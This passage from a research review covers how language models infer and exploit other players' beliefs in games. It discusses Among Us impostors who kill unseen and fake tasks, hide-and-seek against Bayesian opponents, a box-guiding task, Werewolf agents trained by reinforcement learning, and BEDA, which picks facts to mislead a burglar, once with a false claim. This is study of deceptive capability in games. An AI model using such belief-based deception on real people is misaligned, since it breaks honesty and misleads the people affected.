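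It is also unclear whether lying helped the impostor avoid ejection. The group voted it out after about 75% of the meetings in which it told a checkable lie, but we don't have the same figure for meetings in which it told no lie.

### Deceiving by action as well as by speech

In text-only games, most of the evidence about deception comes from what players say. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us in Minecraft's three-dimensional world for models that process images as well as text, with two impostors against six crewmates. They identified 23 kinds of deceptive act, from pretending to work on a task to inventing an eyewitness account, and used a model to label them.

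In 192 games played by GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3.6-27B, the acts most closely associated with impostor wins were non-verbal. Winning had a correlation of 0.43 with killing when nobody was watching, 0.41 with fleeing afterwards, 0.16 with accusing someone else, and essentially none with making up an alibi.

These correlations don't show that deceiving by action works better than deceiving by speech. Every unwitnessed kill removes a crewmate, which brings the impostors closer to victory whatever anyone believes. Crewmates won by voting out both impostors in only 7 of the 192 games. If votes rarely decide the result, talk has little chance to affect it, although the impostors' talk may be one reason the votes failed.

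Pretending to work on tasks is a better example, because its only effect is to make an impostor look like a crewmate. Ahn and colleagues also ran 1,152 games among 12 models and examined the three best and three worst impostors. The best (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) faked tasks an average of 12.6 times per game, and the worst (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 26B) 1.9 times. However, Kimi K2.5 relied more on false statements, and it won 67% of its games as impostor. A comparison of only six models can suggest which behaviour matters but can't establish it, and a model that plays better in general may also fake more tasks.

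In this study's 192 games, some impostors kept an explicit, regularly updated estimate of what each player believed and intended, while others kept only a list of recent events. The impostors with only the list won slightly more often, though the difference was not significant. Keeping a written record of beliefs therefore brought no measurable benefit, perhaps because the record was inaccurate.

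### Hide-and-seek against an opponent with known beliefs

To check whether a model tracks an opponent's beliefs accurately, researchers need to know what the opponent believes. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) therefore had language models play against programs whose beliefs the researchers could read.

This game has the same rules as the earlier two-gate game, with two options in place of the gates. The seeker takes the observer's role and the hider takes red's. A match lasts 50 rounds.

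Some opponents follow simple habits, such as repeating a choice that won and changing one that lost. Others, called ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2, use recursive Bayesian reasoning and resemble the zero-order, first-order and second-order agents described earlier. For these opponents, the researchers could read two probabilities before every round:

- *b*, the opponent's belief that the language model will choose option 1
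- *q*, the probability that the opponent itself will choose option 1

Xie and colleagues scored the model's payoff, its forecast of *q* and its report of *b* separately. They measured error in the forecast and the report as the squared difference between the model's number and the true one.

In the gate game, an agent can earn a high payoff with a poor forecast of its opponent's move. If red will go left with probability 0.9, an observer that forecasts 0.55 and one that forecasts 0.85 both guard the left gate and earn the same payoff, although their squared errors are about 0.12 and 0.0025. Even a good forecast doesn't show that an agent models its opponent's beliefs, because the agent could have made it by spotting a pattern in the opponent's moves.

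### Using a belief and inferring one

Xie and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 could infer what another player believed from what had happened in a match, and whether it could use that information sensibly when told it. They used recorded matches so that the model's answers couldn't change what happened next.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Result |
|---|---|
| The opponent's exact rules and starting state | Forecast within 0.001 of the truth in 52 of 54 decisions |
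| Only the history of play | Average belief error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 0.5 |
| The history and its own estimate of the belief | Best action in 36 of 54 decisions |
| The history and the opponent's true belief | Best action in 52 of 54 decisions |

GPT-5.4 could carry out the recursive calculation when given the rules. It could also use a belief supplied to it, which reduced its average forecast error from 0.043 to 0.015. It made significantly worse choices with a belief from a different match than with the true one, so the content of the belief mattered.

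But GPT-5.4 could not reliably infer the belief from the history. Its reports had about twice the error of a program that always answers 0.5. This comparison slightly understates its ability, because the true beliefs were usually close to 0.5. If the true belief is 0.6, a report of 0.8 is on the correct side of 0.5 but has a larger error than a report of 0.5. Poor calibration is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Replacing GPT-5.4's estimates with the true beliefs raised its share of best actions from 67% to 96%, which should not have happened if the estimates had usually been on the correct side of 0.5.

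Asking GPT-5.4 to report the opponent's belief didn't help much either. In a separate set of 24 matches, its average forecast error was 0.064 when it reported only the forecast and 0.059 when it also reported the belief, a difference well within the margin of error. A predictor trained specifically on such opponents had an error of only 0.019 with the same observations. The observations therefore contained useful information that GPT-5.4 failed to extract, although the predictor had the advantage of training.

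Using a supplied belief may not require much understanding either. A hider that expects the seeker to go left will tend to go right, so the seeker can follow a simple rule and go the opposite way from what the hider expects. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this, and also warn that the 54 decisions come from just six matches and that the game has only two actions.

### Does it help to tell a model to think about beliefs?

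In live matches against ToM2, GPT-5.4 gained about 9 points per match as the hider when it had to write down the opponent's strategy and predicted move, and the best reply, before choosing. As the seeker it gained 1.7 points, which could be chance. The same format made Qwen2.5-32B lose about 27 to 32 points more per match against the opponent that repeats winning choices. Writing out a prediction can make a model act on a wrong idea that it might otherwise have ignored.

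Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, tested a more direct instruction. One agent knows which of two boxes holds a reward, and has to guide or mislead another through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. In some trials, they prompted the informed agent to represent the other's belief and try to influence it. Across 11 open models with at most 15 billion parameters, the instruction produced no reliable change in the expected direction.

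Most models' signals did not point consistently to either box. InternVL 14B's did, but the agent watching it ignored them. Deception can't succeed against an observer who doesn't respond to evidence, so a deceiver's failure in such a test may be partly due to the observer.

PCM-LLM, a hybrid system with a separate, hand-designed module for beliefs, came closest to the expected results in every condition. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that linking beliefs explicitly to actions is enough for the task. In the competitive trials, however, the deceiver's movements and gaze still pointed mostly towards the correct box, and the observer tended to go the other way. The observer's own distrust may therefore have misled it as much as any false signal did.

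### What reward training adds

A model that doesn't infer beliefs well when prompted might learn to do so through reinforcement learning. The existing experiments reward different things.

Xu and colleagues, in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, had GPT-3.5 deduce the other players' roles and propose several things to say or do. A separate policy, trained by reinforcement learning, then picked one. Its reward depended on how the game went, not on how accurately it judged anyone's beliefs. The trained agents beat earlier agents that relied on prompts alone, and played competitively in games with people. Kao and colleagues caution that players in those games spoke in turns, which may favour a program over people used to free conversation.

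Sarkar and colleagues did put beliefs into the reward. Their method, described earlier, rewards crewmates in Among Us for making the truth more believable. The crewmates were also trained to identify the impostor from the discussion. Together, these changes roughly doubled their win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the belief reward went to the crewmates, who are the honest side, the result shows that a language model can learn to change others' beliefs for a reward, but not that it would learn to deceive this way.

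Xie and colleagues' training experiments show that a model can learn to play better without tracking beliefs accurately. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the best action in recorded situations, which raised its score as seeker against ToM2 from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match. A version that also learned to write out its prediction played better too, but its predictions had two and a half times the error of always answering 0.5.

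They then rewarded accuracy directly. After one run that rewarded good forecasts, Qwen2.5-7B's stated prediction, best reply and final action agreed with one another more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts were still less accurate than always answering 0.5. In a small trial that also penalised wrong belief reports, the seeker's average payoff rose from −13.7 to −4.3, while the share of opponent moves it predicted correctly fell from 70% to 60%. Its belief reports had about four times the error of always giving the same answer. The trial had only six matches per role, so it shows only that better play doesn't guarantee more accurate beliefs.

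### BEDA: leaving the inference to a separate network

If language models use beliefs better than they infer them, a designer can give the inference to another program. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, do this with a small network that reads the conversation and a list of facts. For each fact, it estimates the probability that the fact is true and the probability that the listener knows it. The system then selects facts by one of two rules:

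- To compete: P(fact is true) ≥ 1 − ε and P(listener does not know it) ≥ 1 − ε
- To cooperate: P(fact is true) ≥ 1 − ε and P(listener knows it) ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose ε is 0.1. A speaker that is 95% sure of a fact and 92% sure that its rival hasn't heard it may use the fact to compete. If it were only 60% sure that the rival hadn't heard it, it would have to choose another fact. Once the speaker has selected a fact, an unmodified language model writes a message around it.

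Li and colleagues tested the competitive rule in a game where a keeper tries to make a burglar open the wrong container. In one example, the watch is in a resin container, and the keeper truthfully mentions a noise coming from that container to make it seem suspicious. The burglar picks the other container. They tested the cooperative rule by having two agents find a mutual friend.

| Task and model | Success without belief estimates | With random beliefs | With BEDA |
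|---|---|---|---|
| Mislead the burglar, GPT-3.5 | 78.4% | 80.2% | 86.9% |
| Mislead the burglar, GPT-4.1-nano | 52.7% | 59.3% | 73.3% |
| Mislead the burglar, LLaMA 2 7B | 56.4% | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| Mislead the burglar, LLaMA 2 13B | 46.6% | 43.7% | 51.6% |
| Mislead the burglar, LLaMA 3.1 8B | 36.3% | 41.3% | 46.1% |
| Mislead the burglar, Qwen2.5 7B | 47.6% | 52.3% | 64.8% |
| Mislead the burglar, Qwen2.5 14B | 80.2% | 80.9% | 92.7% |
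| Find the friend, GPT-3.5 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 41.1% |
| Find the friend, GPT-4 | 75.0% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| Find the friend, GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 33.3% | 70.4% |
| Find the friend, Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3% | 15.9% | 31.9% |
| Find the friend, Qwen2.5 14B | 55.7% | 41.1% | 64.1% |

The comparison with random beliefs is the most informative because it keeps the selection step and removes only the accuracy of the beliefs. BEDA outperformed random beliefs with every model, by an average of 9.5 percentage points in the burglar game. The cooperative results were less even across models. BEDA's average gain over using no belief estimates was 9.3 points, but only 4 points when GPT-3.5 is excluded.

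In a third task, negotiators divided camping supplies. With GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 7B, BEDA's agreements were worth more on average than those of the other methods. The network identified beliefs correctly 74% of the time in this task, compared with about 90% in the other two.

Selecting what to say also mattered. An earlier system, MindDial, gives the language model all the estimated beliefs and lets it decide how to use them. With GPT-4, MindDial found the friend 76.0% of the time, hardly more often than with random beliefs.

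BEDA's competitive rule checks whether a fact is new to the listener, but not what the listener will conclude from it. A new fact could also lead the burglar to the watch, so the language model still has to present the fact in a misleading way. The rule doesn't keep the message truthful either. In the example above, the keeper also said the other container had been untouched for a while, although someone had opened it three hours earlier.

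The small network's task is easier than GPT-5.4's was in hide-and-seek. It is trained on conversations labelled with what the listener knows, and it only has to judge whether the listener knows each fact on a list the designers supply. The keeper's system can therefore estimate whether the burglar knows about the noise, but it can't detect a misunderstanding that the designers didn't list.
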